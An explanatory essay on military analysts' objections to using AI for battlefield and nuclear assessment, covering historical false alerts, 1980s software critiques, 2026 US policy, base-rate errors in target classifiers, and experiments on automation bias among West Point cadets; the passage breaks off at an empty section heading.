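# Military analysts' objections to delegating nuclear and battlefield assessment to machines

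## What is being handed to machines, and who objects?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, judge what an enemy is doing, and propose a response. In the United States, this practice has moved from trials into regular operations in recent years. Many military analysts object to parts of it, most strongly where nuclear weapons are involved. Their objections concern which parts of a decision a machine should perform and how well a person can check the result, and few of them object to computers in war as such.

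Much of the argument depends on the difference between assessing, recommending and deciding. A machine that assesses judges what is happening and what it means, for example that a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher or that an attack is under way. A machine that recommends also proposes an action, and one that decides starts the action without waiting for anyone. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that most military AI in use assesses or recommends. Such software, usually called a decision-support system, gathers and sorts data and offers assessments or recommendations to a person, who formally decides.

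### From sensor to order

A decision to use force passes through roughly six steps: detect, identify, assess, recommend, approve, act. Software can enter at any of them.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an invented but realistic case of a conventional strike. Intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in their area. Its AI agents, programs that carry out chains of tasks with little supervision, combine intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and civilians' social media posts about unusual military movement. The analysts get back a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. By this point, software has done nearly all the identifying and assessing.

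A targeting analyst then picks one target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system matches available aircraft or launchers with munitions. Fresh intelligence suggests the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already in place. The munition at hand has a larger blast radius, so the system updates its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

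People choose which target to pursue and whether to strike it, but both choices start from the software's output. An analyst who picks from the software's list has little reason to think about a site it leaves out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

Military writers use the term "human in the loop" when a system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some defences against incoming missiles work that way because there is so little time to respond. Both terms describe a person's control over whether the system acts, and a person can have that control while knowing very little about how the software reached its answer.

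Early warning means the satellites, radars and analysis that report a possible missile attack. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from monitoring and planning to the order to use them, which in the United States is the President's decision. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, equipment and procedures through which that authority works. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five functions that US doctrine assigns to NC2. Situation monitoring covers detection, identification and much of the assessment. Planning produces the options, decision-making covers the review and consultation before any use of the weapons, and force direction carries out the order. Force management is the routine work of training crews and maintaining weapons. The US Air Force alone owns more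 than 100 separate NC3 systems.

A false alert on 3 June 1980 is a good nuclear example because only the computers failed. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, reconstructed it in *Computers and People* (1985). At 1:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, the command in Colorado that ran the warning system, but NORAD had no sign of any launch. The screens cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and a separate display in the Pentagon showed submarine-launched ones.

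The duty controller in Nebraska ordered bomber crews to their B-52s to start the engines. Crews raised the readiness of land-based missiles, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. Meanwhile, the senior duty officers of the three centres conferred. They doubted that an attack was under way because NORAD saw nothing, the indications followed no logical pattern, and the centres were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. NORAD left the system as it was, hoping the fault would repeat. It did so three days later, and bomber crews were sent to their aircraft again. Engineers eventually traced the fault to one failed chip in a communications computer.

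Machines did the detecting and displaying that night, but the officers had to judge what the reported missiles meant and what to do about them without advice from software. They had numbers on a screen, a telephone, and some sense of what a real attack would look like. An AI system in early warning would take over part of that comparing and judging, even if the same people kept the authority to order a launch.

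### The first round, in the 1980s

Borning belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed much of what the Pentagon then planned to do with computers. One of the main targets of such critics was *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to spend about 600 million dollars over five years on "machine intelligence".

DARPA's planners started from the failure of an automatic aircraft-tracking radar in a recent conflict. Four planes approached together and then split off in four directions, and the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but engineers needed several days to program it at home and fly it out to the field. DARPA concluded that armed forces needed software that could cope with surprises.

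One of DARPA's three planned demonstrations was a battle management system for an aircraft carrier group. The system would build a picture of the battle, generate hypotheses about what the enemy intended, rank them by likelihood and explain the ranking. It would then propose courses of action and simulate the outcome of each. Once the commander had selected one, it would write the operation plan and send it out. DARPA estimated that the system would need about 20,000 rules, while the expert systems of the day (programs that apply specialists' knowledge as written rules) averaged about 2,000. For defence against nuclear missiles, the planners thought events would move so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely. In the next sentence, they conceded that the factors bearing on the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable.

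The replies came quickly. Severo Ornstein and his co-authors, in a 1984 article that Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, quotes, put the programme down to "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate". Edmund Berkeley, who edited *Computers and People*, had a more technical complaint, and he put it as arithmetic. If each of 10,000 steps in a program has a 99.99 per cent chance of going right, the chance that every step goes right is

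0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37,

or a little better than one in three. (This assumes that steps fail independently and that a single failure spoils the result. Engineers design systems precisely to avoid the second condition, so the sum is a warning rather than an estimate.) Berkeley also argued that nobody could test such a system properly. A defence against 100 missiles launched within ten minutes would meet its first realistic trial on the day of the attack.

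The argument soon spread to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed missile shield, which depended on the same sort of software. David Parnas, a former member of the Pentagon's panel on computing for the shield's battle management, explained in *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985) why he believed the project would miss its goals. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects his articles from those years, including one on the software problem for *The Atlantic*. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that the shield's battle management software would cause a catastrophic failure. The Heritage Foundation, which defended the project, disputed that finding in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*.

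The government never built the shield. By Salisbury's account, DARPA's programme cost more than a billion dollars between 1983 and 1993, and its AI goals had vanished by 1990. Software that worked in one carefully defined setting would not work in another. Speech recognition and natural language processing did much better, and both came into military and commercial use.

The critics were right about that generation of software, but it is less clear how much of their case still applies. The objection that such systems cannot be built is much weaker now. Apart from the simulated outcomes, the 1983 battle management system closely resembles the one in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, in which software also ranks the options and a commander selects one. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can also take open-ended questions that a rule-based program could not handle,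 though some of their fluent answers are false. The objection about testing has held up better, since nobody has a nuclear war to test on. The software's reasoning has also become harder to explain. DARPA could advertise expert systems as programs that explained their own reasoning, but present systems mostly rely on neural networks, which learn patterns from data. Messmer notes that it is hard to understand how such a network reached a decision and that the decision may not be repeatable.

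### The analysts today

Computer scientists led the objections in the 1980s. Most now come from military analysts, a looser group of retired officers, researchers at staff colleges and think tanks, arms-control specialists, former officials, and wargamers, who study decisions by having people play out simulated conflicts. These categories often overlap. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, used to run Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort, begun in 2017, to apply AI to military imagery. He now writes about the danger that AI could reach nuclear decisions unnoticed.

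Military analysts raise four main objections. The machine's assessment may be wrong. The person who is supposed to check it may not catch the error. Machine advice may escalate a crisis. And after a disaster, it may be unclear who should be held responsible.

Analysts can hold any one of these views without the others, and they share no common position. None of the writers discussed here wants the armed forces to give up AI. Messmer thinks that AI in early warning could lower the risk of nuclear war, because software that recognises patterns faster than people can would give leaders more time to think, but she warns that a false alarm from such a system could be devastating. Shanahan accepts that AI might improve warning, help to verify arms-control treaties and make warheads safer, but he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits where AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the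 human role in a launch. Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept decision-support systems in conventional war and ask for better testing, training for the officers who use them, and a named person accountable for each engagement.

### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

The US government considers moving too slowly the greater danger. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum to the department's leadership. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth gave a speech on the subject three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The department publicly calls the policy its AI Acceleration Strategy.

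Hegseth's memorandum sets up seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In the terms used above, the project covers everything from assessment to the point just before action. Another project, GenAI.mil, is meant to give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models at every level of classification. Three million is the size of the workforce, not a count of users.

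The rest of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wants new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He creates a board that can waive any requirement not written into law, and he lists testing and certification among the areas where obstacles must be removed. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems face a budget review. His justification is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what its operators intend. This argument has some merit. If rivals adopt better tools sooner, caution also leads to deaths, and a year-old model may well make more mistakes than a new one. But 30 days is very little time to find out how a new model fails, and the analysts doubt that these systems are reliable under unfamiliar conditions.

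Palantir's Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-supported command and targeting software and the clearest case of a decision-support system in use. Maven reportedly incorporated Claude, Anthropic's large language model, when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo. They report that the United States used decision-support systems in its operations in Iran, and Scharre and Depp (2026) describe AI support there for intelligence analysis and planning. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers fully or partly autonomous weapons but not software that only generates and ranks targets, on the presumption that the person who approves the strike is still exercising judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think that presumption is flawed, and much of the evidence about human checking bears on whether they are right.

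The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has more to do with machines that act. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 at a Marine Corps base in Virginia, as a command under a four-star officer that would spread drones and robotic systems across the armed forces. The department intends to test these systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The United States has 11 combatant commands, and the most recent addition was Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). In October, Hegseth said that each of the armed services would also set up its own component, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. MeriTalk's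 *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) put the command's creation about a year away.

### Three accounts of AI in nuclear forces

Hegseth's January memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although one of its projects concerns deterrence and some of its initiatives are in classified annexes. Outside experts have had to judge the nuclear side from public information, and their views at first seem to contradict one another.

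Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. Scharre and Depp said in June 2026 that nuclear AI was clearly a secondary priority at the Pentagon. Three months later, Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that integration was already under way.

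The first and last of these statements were made a year apart, and some of the difference between them may reflect real change, but most of it comes from what each author is counting. Shanahan's negative finding is about states' intentions and covers only formal nuclear command systems. In the same passage, he calls indirect integration through adjacent systems "all but certain". Scharre and Depp are ranking the Pentagon's priorities. They find that it is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, but add that nuclear work continues, citing AI for cybersecurity in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). That use puts AI inside NC3, which goes beyond what Shanahan had seen evidence of a year earlier, but it is very different from using software to judge whether an attack is under way.

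Williams uses the broadest definition, counting intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the general information environment around leaders, because all of these can affect how a government reads a warning or an adversary's intentions. Under that definition, Shanahan would agree with her that AI is coming into use. But her examples of such uses come from conventional wars, in Ukraine and Iran, and they show only that the tools exist and that armed forces rely on them. None of the three accounts establishes whether an AI-generated assessment has yet shaped a nuclear decision.

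None of the three accounts describes a machine with authority to launch, which governments have been fairly willing to rule out in public. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Frudd (2026) reported for The Epoch Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI more generally. Neither promise stops a government from using AI to detect, identify, assess or recommend, so long as a person gives the order.

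## How well can a machine assess a battlefield?

Some battlefield assessments are easy enough to leave to a machine. CAPTOR, a US Navy mine that entered service in 1979, was anchored in deep water, listened for Soviet submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work explains why the risk of a mistake was so low. There were no civilians at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew to avoid the minefields. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers on land, had a harder task. It could search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It did well in tests, but Pentagon leaders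 never fielded it because they worried that it would hit the wrong target, especially over larger areas or on longer missions.

Both weapons only had to recognise an object, but a decision-support system may also have to judge what an enemy intends. Probasco, Toner, Burtell and Rudner (2025), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour. Software can calculate where a missile will land, but nobody has an accurate model of what an enemy commander will do next. Probasco and her colleagues think some of that uncertainty will remain however much data a force collects.

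### Where the errors come from

A neural network needs many training examples that resemble the cases it will meet later. War provides few of these because large wars are rare and each involves different equipment, terrain and habits. A network trained on photographs of tanks in a desert may have learned the colour of sand along with the shape of a turret, and it can fail in a snowy forest without any drop in its confidence score. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, warns of a related problem called overfitting, in which a model fits the chance details of its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

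Somebody also has to label the examples, marking which people in a video were fighters, but often nobody ever finds out. If the labels come from what soldiers believed at the time, the network will learn their mistakes too.

Enemies deliberately make these problems worse. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side (*The Triage Trap*, 2026). His team used AI to monitor a hotel's surveillance cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them put on a simple disguise, lowered his head and left by a side exit. The system ranked that camera feed below others with more confident matches, so nobody looked at it. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert also cites public reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in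 which one side lost about half its forces while striking decoys.

Talbert more or less concedes that these are anecdotes, and decoys fooled people long before armies used software. But human analysts have different blind spots. If a whole army runs the same model, a disguise that works once will work everywhere until engineers retrain the model.

Stored data also become outdated. Units move, and a warehouse that held ammunition when somebody last checked can become a clinic. The system's confidence will not fall as a record ages unless its designers have built that in. Probasco and her colleagues point out that good data are hard to maintain as well as to gather. AI may make maintenance harder, since it lets a force draw on far more records than its staff could recheck.

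Information can go out of date very quickly in combat, even about one's own side. Larry Lewis gives an example in *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 paper published by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. In March 2003 a company of US Marines crossed a bridge at Nasiriyah in Iraq. Another company, pinned down behind them and unaware of where they had gone, called for air support. The pilots were told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge, and they made at least eight attacks on what they took for enemy pickup trucks. At least ten Marines died. No AI was involved, but a machine that relied on the same false report could have made the same mistake.

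The last of these problems, which Messmer raises, is that officers cannot see the model's reasons. A neural network uses millions of numerical weights to turn an image into a score, and no single weight corresponds to a reason such as "it has a gun barrel". An officer can compare the score with other evidence but cannot trace the reasoning to find an error. In June 1980 the duty officers doubted the missile alert partly because the indications followed no logical pattern. They could not have seen this from a single figure for the probability of attack.

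Large language models can give reasons for their answers when asked, but those reasons are also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Probasco and her colleagues warn that such models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. Opacity matters much less when engineers can test a system thousands of times against known answers. They can test whether a system recognises a type of aircraft this way, but can hardly do the same for judging whether a mobilisation is a bluff.

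### What "90 per cent accurate" leaves out

Even if a classifier overcame all these problems and found 90 per cent of combatants, that figure would be little evidence that a person it flagged was a combatant.

In a hypothetical example, a district has 100,000 people, 2,000 of them combatants. A classifier flags 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
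|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 people on the list, 1,800 are combatants, which is about 27 per cent. Nearly three in four are there by mistake.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let *N* be the number of people, *p* the share who are combatants, *s* the share of combatants that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags. The number of correct flags is *s* × *p* × *N*, and the number of wrong ones is *f* × (1 − *p*) × *N*. The share of flags that are correct is the first number divided by the sum of the two. *N* cancels, leaving

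share correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the numbers above, this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) ≈ 0.27.

Most of the flags are wrong because *p* is low, so even a small error rate among the many civilians produces more false flags than correct ones. Finding more of the combatants barely helps, since catching every one would raise the share of correct flags to only 29 per cent. Cutting false alarms helps a great deal, but *f* would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent for nine flags in ten to be correct. If half the people in view were combatants, as they might be near a front line, about 95 per cent of the original classifier's flags would be correct. A test result from one setting can therefore be badly misleading in another, even if the classifier has the same error rates in both.

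Overall accuracy is no better a guide. This classifier sorts 94.9 per cent of people correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98 per cent of them.

The usual answer is that nobody attacks on a single flag. A second check would make the list much more accurate if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, and applied only to the people already on the list, it would keep 1,620 combatants and 245 others, so 87 per cent of the remaining names would be correct. But if both checks rely on phone contacts, both will wrongly flag a shopkeeper who takes calls from fighters.

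### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The US military tried machine-processed assessment on a national scale during the Vietnam War. In October 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the CIA for a computer system to measure progress in the countryside, where it was hard to tell who was winning. The result was the Hamlet Evaluation System, whose history Belcher tells in *Sensing, Territory, Population*. A three-person team designed and programmed it in two weeks, and it ran until 1973.

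Every month, American advisers in each of South Vietnam's 235 districts visited the hamlets with Vietnamese officials and graded each hamlet on 18 indicators, from E (worst) to A (best). The indicators covered enemy military and political activity, the hamlet's defences, administration, health and schooling, and the economy. Clerks in Saigon put the results on punch cards, one per hamlet and 11,355 a month, and a computer averaged the grades and printed maps with a letter for every hamlet. The designers wanted numbers because commanders did not read the earlier, long written reports, and because officials hoped that standard worksheets would restrain the advisers' prejudice and optimism.

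But averaging could make a hamlet that the insurgents had thoroughly organised look nearly secure. If an E counts as 1 and an A as 5, a hamlet with the worst grade on all three indicators of enemy political activity and the best on the other fifteen averages 78 / 18 ≈ 4.3, better than a B.

Reporters found another weakness at a press conference in December 1967. The system showed 500,000 more people living in secure conditions than the year before, and about the same number had moved into refugee camps. One journalist asked whether the advisers were counting refugees as secured. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, did not deny it. He said it depended on how one defined a refugee, and that people who came into secure areas did improve the security figures. He also acknowledged that a hamlet might look secure because its young men were away fighting for the other side.

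The Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, began the following month, and the system had given no warning of it. Congressman John Tunney investigated the system and reported in December 1968. His verdict was "Garbage in, garbage out". Advisers served for twelve months, so their replacements had little training and little to compare with. Villagers had good reason to be careful about what they told a foreigner in uniform, because insurgents nearby might kill them for cooperating. Many years later George Allen, the CIA officer who had helped design the system, said that it never had an accurate count of hamlets. By his account it started with 13,000, and about 2,000 of them disappeared, largely because American bombing drove people out of the countryside.

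In *Are We Winning?* (2014), a history of how the US military has measured progress in war, Mushen and Schroden judge that the era's numerical methods, this one included, were highly unreliable and left out local context. Connable (2012), in *Embracing the Fog of War*, finds similar weaknesses in the centralised numerical assessments of Vietnam and Afghanistan. The ratings still had some value. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* uses them as data and finds that attacks on civilians varied with how much territory each side controlled, as existing theories of civil war predict, a pattern that would be unlikely if the ratings were noise. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, wanted a similar system in Afghanistan, where he thought commanders were measuring too much enemy activity and too little else.

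Tet is also a slightly unfair test, since the system graded conditions in hamlets and was not designed to forecast an offensive. Its worst failures occurred before the punch cards reached the computer. Modern systems take much of their data from sensors instead of people who may feel pressure to report progress to a superior. But sensors cannot measure loyalty either, so someone still has to choose a proxy for it. Belcher adds that commanders acted as if the ratings were true, regardless of any doubts about them.

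### From measuring to planning

Campaign planners need to know what will happen if they act, as well as what the situation is now. They often cannot learn this from patterns in past data. In Vietnam, dense population and cultivated land were both signs that the insurgents were weak in an area. But crowding is a sign of safety only while people are free to choose where they live. Once bombing has pushed refugees into a hamlet, its crowding is no longer evidence that it is safe. A program that had learned the correlation would still report an improvement, and a planner who relied on that report might order more bombing.

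In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, argues that a campaign plan is a theory about causes that nobody can prove in advance. He says planners usually lack a decision about what matters most when they cannot have everything. More data will not supply that decision, because the priority is not in the data and a commander has to choose it and answer for it.

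Denzel's team used large language models, mostly Claude Sonnet through Maven, throughout its campaign planning. The planners asked the models to define the headquarters' role, which mixes military readiness, alliance management, policy and diplomacy. The models kept producing tidy frameworks, but each failed at a different point, usually because it treated one role as serving another when it did not really do so. The planners eventually recommended that the commander stop looking for a single framework and accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities.

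Denzel says the models were useful because they made it easy to try out an idea and see where it failed. But he warns that a balanced, well-written plan now takes almost no effort to produce, so a staff can brief one without having chosen anything. He has watched staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

This is one planner's account of one headquarters, with no comparison group. It also combines two claims, and one may be true even if the other is not. Denzel's claim that a commander must choose the priorities is partly about authority, and better software would not change it. Whether software can predict the consequences of each choice is an empirical question, and the answer may change with each generation of models. According to Military Strategy Magazine, trials at the US Army War College with army staff officers from US Northern Command found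 that language models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable long-term memory. Such findings date quickly, and an army could give a model a calculator and a map tool.

### The options a commander never sees

Denzel's worry is about plans that hide a choice, but Talbert is concerned with what he calls the triage trap, in which software determines which options reach the commander before anyone makes a plan. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the others, and the commander can only approve or reject what is left.

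In the table above, for example, a careful reviewer could in principle catch some of the 4,900 civilians on the list, but reviewing the list will not reveal the 200 combatants missing from it. Review also won't reveal explanations that the software leaves out. If the software shows a convoy as "probable resupply, 80 per cent", the officer may never learn that the other 20 per cent was "families leaving".

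Talbert cites reports that Israeli operators spent little time on each target proposed by the Lavender system, though he notes that the reports are politically contested and says his argument does not depend on them. He blames institutions more than software, arguing that if an army promotes officers for speed, they will build and use systems that show one bright box on the screen.

Human staffs have always filtered what generals see. No general looks at every photograph, and a staff that presents three courses of action has thrown out dozens. But a general can ask a staff officer what the staff rejected and why, and the officer may remember. Software has to be designed to provide that information. Talbert wants doctrine to say when a system must show rival explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. He would also hide the system's confidence score until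 the analyst has recorded a judgement. He imagines a screen where approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five, and would make the two equally easy. He exempts missile defence and drone swarms, where survival depends on responding within seconds.

Denzel's experience suggests the trap is avoidable. His planners used the same kind of software to generate more options, and they learned most from the ones that failed. But they had time to do this, unlike an officer choosing a target while the aircraft overhead run low on fuel.

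### When a commander should use such a system

Probasco and her colleagues turn most of these objections into questions for a commander to ask before relying on a decision-support system, and they group the questions under three headings.

The first criterion is scope, meaning whether everyone understands what the system is for. A system is likely to fail in a setting unlike its training data, and a flexible one without a clear purpose invites misuse. CAPTOR would meet this criterion easily, but a general-purpose chatbot used by a planner would struggle because its makers cannot say in advance what people will ask it.

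The second issue is whether the data support the conclusions the system draws. Combat data are scarce and skewed by where the sensors are, by enemy deception, and by who posts on social media. Probasco and her colleagues suggest that traditional intelligence work can be more valuable where data are limited, since analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the context.

Under the third heading, human-machine interaction, they ask commanders to judge the person and the software as a single system. A tired officer who trusts a good model too much may do worse with it than either would alone. Organisations have biases too, and a headquarters may rely on a tool because it is easy to use, especially in an emergency, when leaders will accept more risk.

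They recommend five precautions:

- Commanders should set the time, place and circumstances in which their forces may use a system, and prepare to change its settings as conditions change.
- Operators should have thorough training, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination for their role.
- Units should go through regular certification and share performance figures with the specialists who test the software.
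- Each unit should have a responsible AI officer, much like a safety officer, to spread knowledge and report problems.
- That officer should keep a record of the system's flaws and the users' mistakes.

The last is the easiest and perhaps the most useful, because without such records nobody can know how often these systems are wrong in the field. Regular certification would be hard to combine with Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models, because certifying one model gives little assurance about its successor. The framework also lists questions for a commander to ask without setting thresholds for how bad an answer has to be before he should switch the system off. In wartime he may well decide that a doubtful assessment is better than none.

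### People misidentify targets too

Supporters of military AI reply that the critics are comparing machines with an ideal human observer. The best-known supporter is Robert Work, who in January 2021 was vice-chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress. He said then that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", according to Hot Air's *U.S. has "moral imperative" to develop AI weapons, says panel* (2021). His wording is more careful than the headline because it treats the claim as something to test.

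His CNAS paper followed in April. Citing an analysis of operations in Afghanistan, he wrote that misidentified targets accounted for about half of all civilian casualties caused by the US, and that people made most of those errors. In a footnote, he attributes the figure to Lewis, who had examined more than 1,000 incidents that caused civilian casualties. But he describes it there as the share of *incidents* in which the person deciding whether to attack had mistaken civilians for a lawful target. Lewis's 2018 paper states the finding in terms of casualties and gives no sample size.

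Misidentification's share of incidents could differ greatly from its share of casualties. If five incidents were misidentifications that each harmed one person, and five were bombings that each harmed five bystanders, misidentification would account for half the incidents but a sixth of the casualties. Neither paper shows whether its real share of casualties is higher or lower than its share of incidents.

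Lewis's cases show that the problem is real. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar Province saw four figures digging on a ridge near where the soldiers had come under fire every day that week. The soldiers thought they saw a slung weapon and no headscarves, and attacked. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, who had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. One died and four were wounded. In Uruzgan in 2010, analysts watching drone video reported children in a convoy, but the drone's crew did not pass this on to the troops who were deciding whether to attack. The strike caused 23 civilian casualties.

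Better image recognition might have helped in Kunar, but in Uruzgan the people reading the images had already noticed the children, and their report was lost as it was passed along. Some of the human errors on Lewis's list began with a machine's mistake. In April 2003, a Patriot air defence battery in Iraq misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. Its operator did not check the track, and the system shot down the jet, killing the pilot.

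The argument also requires a number that can be compared with a machine's error rate, namely the share of identifications that were mistaken. A figure of one half, whether of incidents or of casualties, gives only the share of accidents that began with a mistaken identity. Lewis himself proposes that states compare how often autonomous weapons and other weapons hit the wrong target.

A fair test of assessment software would give the same real cases to people alone, to software alone, and to people using the software, with the same information and time to decide. The cases would need known answers, which rules out many of the most important ones. They would also have to come from places where civilians are common and fighters rare, and an opposing team should be free to adapt its disguises. Researchers would count missed fighters as well as wrongly flagged civilians, because otherwise a system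 could score well by flagging nobody.

Machines should also be compared with humans at their best. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan planned operations differently, studying normal civilian routines beforehand and moving decisions out of high-pressure moments. It caused fewer civilian casualties, and Lewis reports that its missions did not appear to suffer. Armies can therefore reduce misidentification without AI, and software should have to outperform these methods as well as the practices of 2008. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, which draws on several thousand incidents, sensibly examines how the harm occurs before considering where AI might help.

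Even if the software clearly won such a trial, using it could increase the number of bad strikes, because armed forces want AI partly in order to strike more often. A force that makes 1,000 strikes and gets 10 per cent of them wrong makes 100 bad strikes. If software halves the error rate and triples the number of strikes, the force makes 150 bad strikes.

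## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Armed forces usually answer worries about wrong assessments by saying that a person checks the software's output before anyone acts on it. That reviewer can still err by trusting the machine too much or too little.

Automation bias, or accepting what a machine reports without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. An officer who approves a strike on a wrongly identified truck makes an error of commission. If nobody looks at a truck because the software raised no alert, that is an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity*, from a research centre at West Point, presents the two as rival reactions to the same system, in which some soldiers refuse to use it and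 others stop questioning it. (Even a reviewer with neither fault can check only what the software shows, which is Talbert's triage trap.)

### An experiment with West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or to an adversary, based on the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

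In most rounds a supposed team member then gave a second opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

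The researchers measured mistakes only in the easier trials, in which a careful person could verify the answer from the picture. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of these trials, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both figures include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

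Bad advice misled the cadets about one time in twelve. This is encouraging, but a military reviewer may not catch eleven errors in twelve. Nothing was at stake in the experiment, and every cadet gave an answer before seeing the AI's. Answering first was a safeguard, much like Talbert's proposal to hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement. A reviewer in a targeting headquarters, by contrast, usually sees the machine's answer first and has to find a reason to disagree.

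The authors think military education may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers at one American academy in 2025, while the public sample dated from 2022 and came from nine countries. In the combined sample, neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would follow bad advice.

The authors also expected the cadets to show less algorithm aversion, but the rates were almost the same: 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are harder to interpret because they count every trial in which correct advice led to no change of answer, as a share of all trials. If about half the advice was correct, participants kept their answer after roughly nine in ten correct suggestions, and in some of those trials they may already have been right. The authors acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust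 of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

### The nine-country experiment

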